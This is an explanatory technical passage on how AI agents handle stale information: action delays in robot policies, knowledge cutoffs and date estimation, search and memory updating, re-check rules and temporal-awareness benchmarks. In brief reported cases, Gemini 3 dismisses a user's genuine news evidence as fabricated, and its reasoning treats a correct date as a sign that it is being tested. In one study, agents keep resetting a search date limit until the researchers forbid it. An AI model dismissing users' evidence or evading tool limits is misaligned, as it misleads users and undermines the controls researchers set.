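The effect of such delays depends on the task. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot that stood still while computing. With a target moving at 10 centimetres a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut the robot's success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% at setting a bowl on a plate, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% at picking up a bowl. When the targets barely moved, even a 200-millisecond delay lowered success by just a few percentage points.

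Part of the loss came from the pauses. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, letting the robot keep moving raised its success at dropping a package into a moving basket from 48.5% to 81.5%, although its observations were on average just as old. The change did not reliably restore success at placing the bowl on the plate, because the bowl has to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre and the plate moves 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds.

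Methods for asynchronous execution differ in what they carry forward. Real-time chunking, introduced in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), carries forward the actions. It fixes the part of the new chunk that overlaps with movements the robot is certain to make, and the model fills in the rest so that the old and new chunks join smoothly. On six real two-armed tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match, an extra 200 milliseconds of delay did not reduce the rate of work. A robot that paused between chunks slowed down steadily as the delay grew, and two methods that averaged overlapping plans shook the robot enough to trigger its safety stop. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), an open model with a computing time of 80 milliseconds, also takes the movements still to come as input.

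In *VLASH*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) correct the model's outdated view of where the robot is, which smooth joins do not do. They add the pending movements to the robot's last known position, in their example s₃ = s₁ + a₁ + a₂, and give the model this future position with the current camera image. They first had to retrain the models, which otherwise made too little use of the position. In a simulator with throwing and catching tasks, VLASH succeeded 81.7% of the time at a delay of four steps, compared with 51.2% for asynchronous execution without compensation. A real robot returned 11 of 20 ping-pong serves with VLASH and none with the three other methods. One of those was plain asynchronous execution, which should react about as quickly, so the corrected position probably explains VLASH's success.

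The camera image is still old, however. In *FutureRTC*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) also predict what the camera will show when the new chunk begins. A small network shifts parts of the model's internal picture according to the pending movements and fills in whatever the arm uncovers, which adds about 3 milliseconds of computing. They compared the methods on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with the delay measured in control steps:

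| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 89.5% | 82.7% | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Real-time chunking | 89.9% | 83.2% | 77.5% | 73.7% |
| VLASH | 88.0% | 83.4% | 79.5% | 74.5% |
| FutureRTC | 94.2% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 88.5% |

To separate the effects of the two corrections, Jiang and colleagues had a smaller model run each new chunk from its first action, without allowing for the delay. With a delay of 20 steps, it succeeded in 0.7% of attempts. Correcting the robot's position raised this to 5.8%, and predicting the image as well raised it to 67.5%. The 0.7% baseline exaggerates the gain, because the same model reached 56.2% when it just skipped the actions whose time had passed. Objects in LIBERO also stay still unless the robot touches something, so nearly every change the network had to predict resulted from the robot's own movements.

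Results from different papers are hard to compare. Agouzoul used the same small model and tasks as Jiang and colleagues and, with a delay of 20 steps, measured a success rate of only 10–12% without compensation. One difference is that his robot carried out 50 actions from each chunk, while theirs carried out 25.

Agouzoul compared four methods under equal conditions. The best in most of his tests was a small extra network that adjusts every action using the newest observation, so it relies more on new observations than on prediction. VLASH did nearly as well at the longest delays on LIBERO, at 55–56%, but in that test it received the robot's true future position, which a real robot would not have. In longer-chunk tests in the throwing and catching simulator, training VLASH for delays of up to 15 steps instead of four improved its results at delays of six steps or more, but lowered them by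 nearly 10 percentage points at short delays.

A faster model reduces the need to predict the present. *FlashVLA* (2026) cuts the time per step on LIBERO from 53.8 to 22.1 milliseconds and reaches 97.8% success with one step of delay, slightly above the 96.9% that the slower model reaches when it waits.

### Predicting the next screen

Agents that operate phones and computers through the screen use prediction less. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) observes that most of them choose an action from the current screen and the history, without predicting its result. Developers have begun to add world models to make these predictions. *SeerGuard* (2026), which uses them to catch unsafe actions before they happen, divides the models into those that describe the next screen in words and those that generate it as an image.

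*MobileDreamer* (2026) belongs to the first kind. It predicts the relevant parts of future screens as structured text, several steps ahead and for several possible actions, which raised an agent's success rate on a set of Android tasks. Image models have a weakness that *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) calls an identity shortcut. Much of a screen often stays the same after a click, so a model trained to reproduce the whole picture may learn to copy the current one and miss the change. The paper's model instead predicts a compact numerical summary of the next screen and is trained to make this summary differ from the current screen's.

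These models predict what a click will do, which helps an agent choose between clicks. They help less when the screen changes while the agent is thinking. Chen and Wang point out that planning ahead does not by itself update where the agent clicks, so an agent with a good plan can still click on an empty spot.

### What an agent can predict

An agent has a record of its own pending actions, but usually has no record of what other people are about to do. Suppose colleagues start ten unneeded servers every round without telling the agent. With fresh reports, the agent would find ten surplus servers each round and remove them. With reports two rounds old, it always misses the 20 servers started since the report, even if it accounts perfectly for its own removals, and the surplus settles at 30. If the agent notices the pattern and adds 20 to its estimate, the surplus returns to ten. This correction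 works only while the colleagues keep starting servers at the same rate.

For events that really are random, even the best possible predictor may be of little use. Karamzade and colleagues give an example with two states, each of which requires a different action. The right action in the first state earns a point, and a wrong action in either state ends all further rewards. After every correct action, the next state is the second one with probability δ and otherwise the first. An agent that sees the current state never makes a mistake. An agent whose observations are one step late has to guess, and the best it can do is always to bet on the likelier state. If γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now, the late agent can earn only this fraction of what the other earns:

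(1 − γ) / [(1 − γδ) · (1 − γ(1 − δ))].

With γ = 0.99, the fraction is 10% when δ is 0.1 and 4% when δ is 0.5. When δ is 0, the next state is certain, so the delay causes no loss.

The overwritten configuration file was one such case. Nothing in the agent's records indicated the colleague's edit, so the agent could have discovered it only by rereading the file.

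## Knowledge cutoffs and an agent's sense of the date

An agent can record when it read a file, but the knowledge in its weights has no timestamp. When it writes a function call or quotes a tax rate from memory, it has no record of when that information was last correct. Developers publish one date for the whole model, the knowledge cutoff, but a model's knowledge becomes sparser over months and ends at different times for different subjects.

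### Why a cutoff is not one date

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" in *Dated Data* for the date of the version of a source that a model matches best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 much-edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well early open models predicted each version. One of these models, RedPajama, predicted versions from mid-2019 best, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

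The cause was the rest of the training data, where over 80% of the Wikipedia texts were versions from before 2023. Web crawls repeatedly collect old copies of pages, and deduplication filters miss copies that differ by a few characters. Developers can counteract this by including the version they want the model to match several times. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that deliberately included its March 2020 Wikipedia copy three times, matched that month exactly.

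Training data also covers recent months thinly because people keep writing about a period for years afterward. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted phrases such as "In 2015" in the training data of OLMo2, an open model with a cutoff of December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second.

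Suppose half of all text about a given month appears within a year, half of the rest in the following year, and so on. After *a* months, the share already written is 1 − 2^(−a/12). At the cutoff, the training data could then contain 75% of the eventual text about events two years earlier, 50% for one year, 29% for six months and 6% for one month. A model that needs about 30% of the text to answer reliably would seem to have a cutoff six months earlier than its real one.

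Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, looked for this point in a large set of models. They asked each one 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find the dates at which the average score dropped. The table shows some of the models released in 2025:

| Model | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Developer's cutoff | Last measured drop | Release |
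|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 | August 2025 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | August 2024 | March 2024 | April 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July 2024 | January 2025 | June 2024 | July 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | December 2024 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | late 2023 | November 2024 | January 2025 | August 2025 |

Some models also had an earlier drop. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may reflect separate phases of training. But eleven models from nine companies had a drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, so a change in the questions, or in web text that all the companies use, seems a more likely cause.

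A model may also err in the other direction, declining to answer questions about events after its stated cutoff even though its training data covers them. Its knowledge then appears to end earlier than it does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that actual knowledge can extend a few months past the stated cutoff.

A newer benchmark, *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), measures the decline as a slope. It has 200 financial questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. The paper fits a high level, then a straight decline, then a low level to each model's monthly accuracy, which gives dates for the start and end of the decline. These dates differ between models and between the four kinds of information tested, such as economic policy and the price moves of single assets.

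In older studies, models were much less accurate about recent events. *NeoQA* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's score on weekly news quizzes dropped sharply around March 2023, nine months before its stated cutoff. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o correctly judged 70% of claims from before 2024 and 49% of those from 2025 or later, though the later claims may also have been harder.

### Estimating today's date

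An agent should first look for a date in its context. The newest timestamp on a file or message sets a lower limit, because today can't be earlier unless a clock is wrong. If the agent finds no date at all, it can still reason from how companies build and release models:

today ≈ L + c + r + u.

L is the latest period that the model's training data covers well, c corrects for the thin coverage between L and the cutoff, r is the lag from cutoff to release, and u is the time since release.

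Pęzik and colleagues list eleven models released in 2025 with a declared cutoff. The last measured drop came a median of five months before the cutoff, and the release a median of eight months after it. The release lag has probably shortened since then. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* already noted that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates. *Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026) gives stated cutoffs as late as June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, so those models came out no more than about five months after their cutoffs. The average value of u is six months, assuming that people use a model evenly over the year after its release.

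This example assumes a model with a cutoff of June 2026 that has detailed knowledge only up to January 2026. The low and high values for c and r below exclude the two lowest and two highest of the eleven models.

| Months to add | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin coverage (c) | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Cutoff to release (r) | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Time since release (u) | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 5 | 16 | 31 |
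| Estimated date | June 2026 | May 2027 | August 2028 |

The three quantities are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the range is somewhat wider than necessary. A sensible answer would be "probably 2027, possibly 2026 or 2028". A model that has learned its own cutoff can skip the first correction. Its best guess is still May 2027, but the range narrows to October 2026 through June 2028.

A model that assumes the current year is the year of its training cutoff is usually wrong. Suppose a model with a January 2026 cutoff is released in November 2026 and used evenly for a year. Ten of those twelve months fall in 2027, and the best single guess for the date is the midpoint, May 2027. Even in December 2026, that guess is off by five months, while a guess of January 2026 is off by eleven.

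### Wrong years and rejected evidence

Models don't seem to make this allowance by default. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the current year implied by a model's verb tenses. After "In 1960 there", a model continues with "was", and after a year far in the future it continues with "will". The implied current year is the first year for which present and future forms are more likely than past ones. Across 13 models without fine-tuning, it differed from the training cutoff by ten months on average. It was too early for eight models and too late for one.

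When someone asks a model what year it is, the answer comes from a later stage of training, fine-tuning on example conversations. Before this stage, a small OLMo2 model gave different years depending on how the question was worded, averaging 2011. Afterwards it always answered 2023, the most frequent year in the fine-tuning data. Both the implied and the stated year therefore reflect the time of training and don't account for the months that pass before someone uses the model.

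A model's statement about its own cutoff is also unreliable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, nearly three years too early. That was the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, so gpt-oss-120b may have been repeating old web text about the earlier model.

A model that is wrong about the year can also reject correct evidence. The best-documented case is Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Google released the model on 18 November 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*). The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had access a day early, told it that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, he showed it news articles and images from that year, and it answered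 that they were fabricated. It accepted the date only once it could search the web.

Search did not always correct a model's sense of the date. In February 2026, the forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quoted Gemini 3's reasoning on several questions about current events. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model gave the right name, but its reasoning described the search results it had used as "alternate reality or satire". In another case, the prompt contained the correct date, and the reasoning treated this as further evidence that the model was being tested. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, but reaching them wasted a good deal of computation.

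A model can dismiss good evidence about the date if it starts with a very low probability for the true one. Suppose it gives a 1% chance to the year being 2025, and treats an article dated 2025 as ten times more likely if the date is real than if someone is playing a trick. One article moves the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%, so a trick is still the better explanation. More articles add little if the same trick could explain them all. A model that accounts for the delay before its release and the time it stays in use afterward might start at 80%, and the same article would raise that to about 98%.

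These cases come from individual users and concern one family of models, so they don't show how common the problem is or whether newer models have it.

### What outdated knowledge does to an agent's work

In software work, a model that has the wrong date can mistake correct data for an error. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reported that the model noticed dates from 2025 while helping with a script in April 2025, and blamed a faulty clock on the user's machine. This mistake is harmless in a chat, but an agent with access to the machine might try to reset the clock to the wrong date.

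The harm from outdated knowledge of a software interface depends on how the interface has changed. If a library has removed a function, the agent's call fails with an error message, and the agent can look up the replacement within seconds. If the function still exists but now returns prices in cents instead of dollars, the program runs and every total is a hundred times too large. A project may also depend on a three-year-old version of a library, and code for the current version will break it. The agent can't infer the installed version or its behavior from the model's knowledge cutoff, so it needs to check which version the project has installed and read the documentation for that version.

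A model receives no error message when a rule changes after its knowledge cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The European Union had made that value its limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff. The model's answer relied on older, less protective US thresholds and did not mention that its information might be out of date.

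A model may present a former officeholder as the current one. *CANDY* (2025), a study of fact-checking in Chinese, found factual inconsistencies, such as "The current president is Joe Biden", in 75% of a sample of time-sensitive items. Only one of the models consistently mentioned its cutoff. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates answers that used to be true from answers the model made up. Llama 2, which had the earliest cutoff of the six models in the study, gave the most answers of both kinds. An answer that used to be true is probably harder to catch than a made-up one, since older web pages will confirm it.

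When a trading agent is tested on past data, its model may already have learned the prices and company results that followed. *FinCutBench* compares periods before and after each model's measured decline in knowledge. Two OpenAI models, Sol and Luna, recalled company earnings significantly less well after the decline, and performance at ranking US assets also fell. The effect varied between markets and tasks, but it means that an agent that does well on last year's market may do worse on today's.

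### Putting the date in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model the date. Van Adrichem and colleagues put a target year between 1900 and 2250 in the prompt of a small OLMo2 model and asked it for the current year. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave the right year about half the time. After fine-tuning on examples with a year in the prompt, it was right for 94.6% of the 351 target years.

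The year implied by the model's grammar matched the target in only 1.7% of cases. When told that it was 2041, the model answered 2041 but still wrote about 2024 and later years in the present or future tense. Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both always stated the right year, but the 27B model, which did best, implied it in 53% of cases and the 9B model in only 1%. Shifting all the years in the fine-tuning data made the implied year match its target in only one of eight attempts. Direct edits to the weights could change the stated year or the implied year, but no single edit changed both. None of these tests involved an agent carrying out a task, so it is unclear how much the implied year affects an agent's decisions.

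Including a date in the prompt has side effects, but they are small for realistic dates. Many models come with code that inserts the current date into every request. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested six models on questions whose answers do not depend on the date. Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, but these changes largely cancelled out, and total scores moved by about two percentage points. Scores fell sharply only with absurd dates. A date in the year 3846 lowered one Llama model's score on a general knowledge test by 36.5 points. The Llama models lost points mostly because they refused to answer. Developers have little reason to leave the date out of an agent's prompt, but they should record it when comparing test results.

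### Search with a controlled date

An agent that knows the date still needs a source such as web search to learn what has happened since its cutoff, and the age of the results matters. Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, tested this with a search tool that returned only pages from before a chosen date. They hid half or three quarters of the words in abstracts of scientific breakthroughs, let agents search for information, and scored how close the completed text came to the original in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match.

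The date limit mattered most for the weakest model, GPT-3.5. In the easier of the two settings, moving the limit changed GPT-3.5's score on papers from 2015 by up to 0.12, and GPT-4o's by only 0.016. In the harder setting, the changes were 0.10 for GPT-3.5 and 0.067 for GPT-4o. When the agents could choose among tools with different date ranges, instructions to reason step by step raised GPT-4's score from 0.783 to 0.859 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 0.794 to 0.607. The agents also tended to reset the date limit until the researchers forbade it.

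One example shows why the stronger models coped. With search limited to the years before 2008, an agent found nothing about the Denisovans, an extinct human group that scientists identified shortly afterwards. It concluded that the work was not yet known at that date and completed the abstract from its own knowledge. This worked because the discovery predated the model by years. The weights contain no information about events after the cutoff, so the experiment probably understates how much an agent depends on fresh results. The models tested are also several generations old.

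One objection to search is that it only moves the staleness from the model's weights to the search index. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that search helps only where someone else keeps the search engine up to date, and that it can't reach private information.

Search indexes can also be stale, but they are easier to correct than a model's weights. An operator can update a single page in an index, whereas producing new weights takes months. Search results often include dates, so the agent can compare two conflicting pages and prefer the later one. For important facts, it can skip the index and open the original source, such as a regulator's website. How often it should do this depends on how often the fact changes.

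The agent also has to detect when it should search, which is harder. The question about lead levels doesn't mention a date, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that even models with search may fail to identify such questions as time-sensitive.

### Stores that correct their old entries

Many agents take facts from a private collection of documents, such as a company's policies. The usual method is to add each new document to the collection and retrieve whichever documents are most similar to a question. Old documents stay in the collection, so the agent may retrieve an outdated version of a policy.

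Li, Liu and colleagues propose a method called ERASE, which corrects the collection whenever a document arrives:

1. It retrieves the stored facts most similar to the new document.
2. A language model decides whether the document supports each fact, leaves it unaffected or makes it false.
3. The model rewrites false facts where it can, and otherwise marks them as false from that date on.
4. It adds the new facts from the document.

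An article about the death of Queen Elizabeth II should also change the entry for Scotland's head of state, even if the article doesn't mention Scotland.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested ERASE on news articles and on simulated conversations in which people mention changes in their lives. For the news and for changes that the speakers stated directly, they report that ERASE was more accurate than an ordinary collection, by 7 to 13 percentage points with the model Mixtral and by 6 to 10 with Llama 3. In the conversations, ERASE raised Llama 3's accuracy on facts that had changed at least twice from 55.2% to 65.2%. Accuracy on facts that had never changed fell from 84.4% to 82.0%, mainly because splitting the text into separate facts loses some detail.

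The method helped little with indirect consequences. If Bob says he has changed jobs, Jane is no longer his colleague, even though nobody says so. After one such change, Mixtral was right about 20% of the time with either method. In the news test, errors most often came from failing to find all the old facts that needed changing. Both models are small and old, so a current one would probably do better.

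ERASE's corrections use more tokens (the word fragments that models process) at the start but save tokens later. Adding a document took about 42,000 tokens, and answering each question took 1,700. Giving the model the whole conversation every time took 7,300 per question and was more accurate. By these figures, ERASE uses fewer tokens overall once people ask about eight questions for every new document.

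### Retraining

Retraining can change the knowledge in a model's weights, and the choice of data matters as much as its date. In OLMo2, a second stage of training on a smaller, curated set of texts moved the implied year from 2021 or 2022 to 2023 or 2024, depending on the model's size. Cheng and colleagues found that the effective cutoff of models trained on the Pile moved earlier when the developers removed the extra copies of the newest Wikipedia. A developer who wants a model to have recent knowledge therefore has to give recent text extra weight.

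Pęzik and colleagues add that major updates are rare because further training can damage what a model already knows. Even a successful update is some months old by the time it reaches users, so a retrained agent still needs the current date and a way to look things up.

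## Estimating how stale information is and when to look again

An agent that can look things up still has to decide when to look again. Suppose it has read that a theatre has seats for tonight. Before booking, it can reread the page or trust what it read earlier. The right choice depends on how likely the seats are to have gone, and on how the harm of a wrong booking compares with the effort of checking again.

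The simplest model assumes that a fact is as likely to change in one minute as in any other, however long it has already lasted. If the fact changes at an average rate λ, the chance that it still holds at age a is

e^(−λa).

Seat availability that changes every 30 minutes on average has a change rate λ of 1/30 per minute. The chance that an old reading still holds is 72% after ten minutes and 37% after thirty.

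Let L be the cost of acting on a false value and c the cost of a fresh look. An agent that doesn't look loses L · (1 − e^(−λa)) on average, so it should look again once

1 − e^(−λa) > c/L.

Solving for the age a gives a > −ln(1 − c/L) / λ. When c is much smaller than L, the right-hand side is approximately c/L times the average time between changes.

If a false value costs $40 and a look costs $0.50, c/L is 1.25%. The agent should then check seat availability again after about 23 seconds. For opening hours that change every two years, it can wait about nine days. The table adds a lower and a higher stake, with the price of a look unchanged:

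| Fact | Average time between changes | L = $4 | L = $40 | L = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat availability | 30 minutes | 4 minutes | 23 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Opening hours | 2 years | 98 days | 9 days | 9 hours |

When seats change twice an hour, acting on a ten-minute-old seat count has an expected loss of $11 at the $40 stake, more than twenty times the price of checking again. The median request in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions took 38 seconds, and an agent that read the seat count at the start of a request that long would need to check it again at the end.

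The rate should count only changes that make the reading stale, so a drop from 40 free seats to 39 doesn't count for someone who wants two. A returned ticket can make an old reading true again. If seats sell out and reappear at the same rate λ, the chance that a reading of age a is wrong is (1 − e^(−2λa))/2, which never exceeds one half. After 30 minutes the chance is 43% instead of 63%, but the re-check time of 23 seconds hardly changes.

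The main drawback of checking a source again is often the wait. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) measured a median of 0.9 seconds to fetch a web page, and one fetch in twenty took longer than about 2.8 seconds. Some servers can report whether a page has changed without sending it again. The paper's simulation assumes that this check takes 0.15 seconds and a full fetch takes 0.8. If the wait is the main drawback, the shorter check is worth making about five times as early as a full fetch.

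### Estimating the change rate from past checks

Junghoo Cho and Hector Garcia-Molina developed the best-known methods for estimating λ for use in a web crawler, a program that collects pages for a search engine. They crawled 720,000 pages every day for four months, according to Fetterly, Manasse and colleagues (2004). Cho (2001) reports in *Crawling the Web* that roughly 40% of the pages he monitored changed almost weekly.

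Suppose an agent checks a page on ten days in a row and finds it changed on six of them. The obvious estimate is six changes in ten days, or 0.6 a day. This is too low, because a check shows only whether the page differs from last time, so several changes in one day count as one. The unchanged days are more informative. Under the model, a day passes without a change with probability e^(−λ). Four of the ten days did, which gives λ = −ln(4/10) = 0.92 a day. Cho adds 0.5 to both counts:

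λ = −ln((4 + 0.5) / (10 + 0.5)) = 0.85 a day.

The correction reduces the bias in small samples. It also keeps the estimate finite when every check finds a change.

Many files and pages carry the date of their last change, which allows a better estimate of the change rate, λ. The simplest version divides the number of detected changes by the total time the agent knows passed without a change. In the example of ten daily checks, the four that found no change contribute four days. If the page had last changed eight hours before each of the other six checks, those add two more days. Six changes divided by six days gives a λ of one change a day.

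Agents usually check at irregular times, whenever a task calls for it. The most likely λ is then the one for which

sum of g / (e^(λg) − 1) over the gaps with a change = total length of the gaps without one,

where g is the length of a gap between checks. If a page changed during a three-day gap and stayed the same during two one-day gaps, the equation is 3 / (e^(3λ) − 1) = 2, so λ is 0.31 a day.

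### Facts without a history

If no check has ever found a change, Cho's formula gives a rate of zero, and the agent would never look again. Sixty days of unchanged opening hours don't justify never checking again, and knowing how often opening hours usually change is more useful here than those 60 days of observation. Hours that change every 20 days on average would still have a 5% chance of lasting 60 days. At the $40 stake, an agent that assumed a 20-day average would check again after six hours, while one that assumed the two-year average would wait nine days.

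One remedy is therefore to base the first estimate on the kind of fact. *ToolCaching* (2026), which stores the results of agents' tool calls for reuse, notes that an encyclopedia lookup may stay valid for weeks and a sensor reading for seconds. The agent can then revise its estimate after each check, using a Bayesian method that Cho describes. Suppose a page is equally likely to change weekly or monthly, on average. A weekly page has a 24% chance of going ten days without a change, and a monthly page has a 72% chance, so after ten days without a change the page is three times as likely to be monthly as weekly.

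An agent can also estimate how often a page changes from a single timestamp. If the page last changed 100 days ago, 100 days is a reasonable first guess at its average time between changes, and the agent should check it again after about 30 hours at the $40 stake. The guess is rough, and for about one page in ten it will be less than a tenth of the true average because the page happened to change recently.

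A program can also learn to predict how long a fact will stay current. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* trained a small neural network to do this and compared it with simple rules. On two outside sets of questions, the network answered far fewer requests from stored copies than it had on the paper's own data. Using too few copies mainly wastes fetches, whereas using too many would produce stale answers. The rules' performance dropped less, and the paper recommends them for unfamiliar data.

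### Where a constant rate misleads

Some changes follow a schedule. A winter timetable may be certain to hold until its last day and to be wrong afterward, so the agent should store the end date with the timetable and doesn't need to estimate a rate of change. Other changes are more common at certain times of the day or week. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites a study in which most web pages changed between 5 a.m. and 5 p.m. Californian time, Monday to Friday. If every change fell within those 60 hours of the week, the rate of change would be 2.8 times the average during them and zero outside them. A copy made on Friday evening would then still be current on Sunday night.

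Changes also come in groups. Suppose a shop changes its price list twelve times a year, in two bursts of six. Under the model, a month-old copy has a 63% chance of being out of date, but the true figure is about 15%, because most months contain no burst. During a burst, the model underestimates the chance of a change, and even an hour-old copy may already be wrong. Related facts can change together too. A shop that moves gets a new address and perhaps new opening hours, so an agent that finds one of these changes should check the other, even if it last checked yesterday.

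The agent knows exactly when its own actions change something. If it inserts ten lines at the top of a file, every line number it noted further down is immediately wrong. The agent can't detect this from any estimate of λ, but it can from its record of its actions, just as a record of pending removals corrected the old server reports.

### Keeping many facts fresh

The re-check rule applies to a fact the agent is about to use. Some agents instead answer from a store of copies that other software refreshes in the background, with a limit on the number of checks. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) describes the crawler's version of this problem, where bandwidth and server restrictions limit how often it can visit each page. If the software refreshes a copy every T days, the copy is correct for this share of the time:

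(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

It seems natural to check a page that changes nine times as often nine times as often. Cho shows that checking all pages equally often keeps more copies correct on average. Suppose one page changes nine times a day and another once a day, and the crawler can make two checks a day in total:

| Checks a day (fast page, slow page) | Fast page correct | Slow page correct | Average |
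|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the change rate (1.8, 0.2) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Equal (1, 1) | 11% | 63% | 37% |
| Best possible (0.24, 1.76) | 3% | 76% | 39% |

On average, the fast page changes again less than three hours after a check, so the agent's copy stays correct only briefly. The result assumes that both pages matter equally and that someone may need either at any time. An agent that needs the fast page for a booking should read it only just before booking.

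Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026), in *ChurnBench*, tested a background store with a simulated company. Their program generated 56,370 events, such as staff leaving and prices changing, and kept a complete record of them. An agent answered 180 questions from stored copies. Singh and colleagues counted an answer as stale if the record showed that it had been correct when the software last refreshed the data but was wrong when the agent gave it. This separates outdated data from faulty reasoning. The table gives the stale answers 28 days after the software built the store:

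| Data | Refresh interval | With refreshes | Without refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User status | 1 day | 0 | 15 |
| Licence assignments | 1 day | 0 | 10 |
| Prices | 7 days | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms | 30 days | 0 | 0 |

Contract terms were 29 days old in both cases and caused no errors, because contracts rarely changed. Prices were at most a week old under the refresh schedule and caused all four remaining errors. Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the change rate times the refresh interval, or λT in the formula above. They used one model and artificial data, but the difference between 4 and 45 errors is too large to be chance.

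### When frequent updates make information older

A crawler has to ask for information, whereas a sensor or monitoring service sends it. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser showed in their 2012 paper that sending updates as often as possible can leave the receiver with older information than sending them less often.

In their simplest case, updates leave the source at random times and wait in line for a link that handles one at a time. Suppose each takes one second on average to get through, with random variation, and let ρ be the share of the time that the link is busy. The average age of the receiver's information, in seconds, is

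1 + 1/ρ + ρ² / (1 − ρ).

The average age is 11 seconds at ρ = 0.1, because the receiver waits a long time between updates. At ρ = 0.9 it is 10.2 seconds, because updates grow old in the queue. The average age is lowest, at 3.5 seconds, when ρ is about 0.53. An agent could create the same queueing problem by sending status requests to a service faster than the service can answer. A link that discards waiting updates when a newer one arrives largely avoids this problem.

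The age of incorrect information, which grows only while the receiver is wrong, leads to a different policy. An update that repeats what the receiver already has does not reduce it. For opening hours, the source should send a message only when the hours change, about once every two years. An agent that receives these notices doesn't need to estimate λ, but it must be able to check that the service still works, because no notice arrives either when the hours are unchanged or when the service is broken.

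### What language models do with elapsed time

To follow the re-check rule, an agent has to know how old its information is, judge how quickly that kind of information changes, and use what it finds when it looks again. Experiments suggest these are three separate abilities, because language models often have one without the others.

A model cannot measure the age of its information by itself. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a model has no access to how long its own output takes to generate. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. The surrounding software therefore has to supply the time, for instance by timestamping every message.

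Cheng, Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested what models do with such stamps. Their dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios, from airline baggage rules to share trading. In each conversation, an agent has already looked something up and the user then asks a follow-up question. Each comes in three versions that differ only in the time before that question. The gaps averaged three seconds, three minutes and three hours in fast-changing scenarios, and three minutes, three days and three months in slow ones. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

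They tested 18 models on these cases. The score averages a model's success on the cases where people wanted a tool call and on those where they didn't, so an agent that always calls the tool gets 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model exceeded 65% with them. When given timestamps, most models called tools more often, whether or not people wanted a call. They also called tools more in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar, which suggests that they treated the number of messages as a sign of how old the information was.

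Telling the models how much time had passed, instead of having them calculate it, improved scores by at most four percentage points. Working out the information's age was therefore not the main obstacle. The models may have misjudged how quickly the information changes, or they may not have considered time at all. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts from six Qwen3 models contained a timestamp.

A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. Further training worked better. Cheng, Moakhar and colleagues trained five small models to prefer the choices people had made in 50 of the scenarios, and all five improved greatly on the other 26. The human votes are an imperfect standard because nobody told the voters how harmful a stale answer or how burdensome another call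 would be, and the re-check rule depends on both.

In the *ChronoState* test (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026), the prompt gives a limit, such as how long a stored result stays valid, so the model doesn't have to judge how quickly information changes. The model then chooses among four actions, such as reusing the result or refreshing it. A model with three billion parameters chose correctly in 37.3% of cases when it wasn't given the elapsed time and 37.4% when it was. After training on examples with timestamps, it reached 98.9%.

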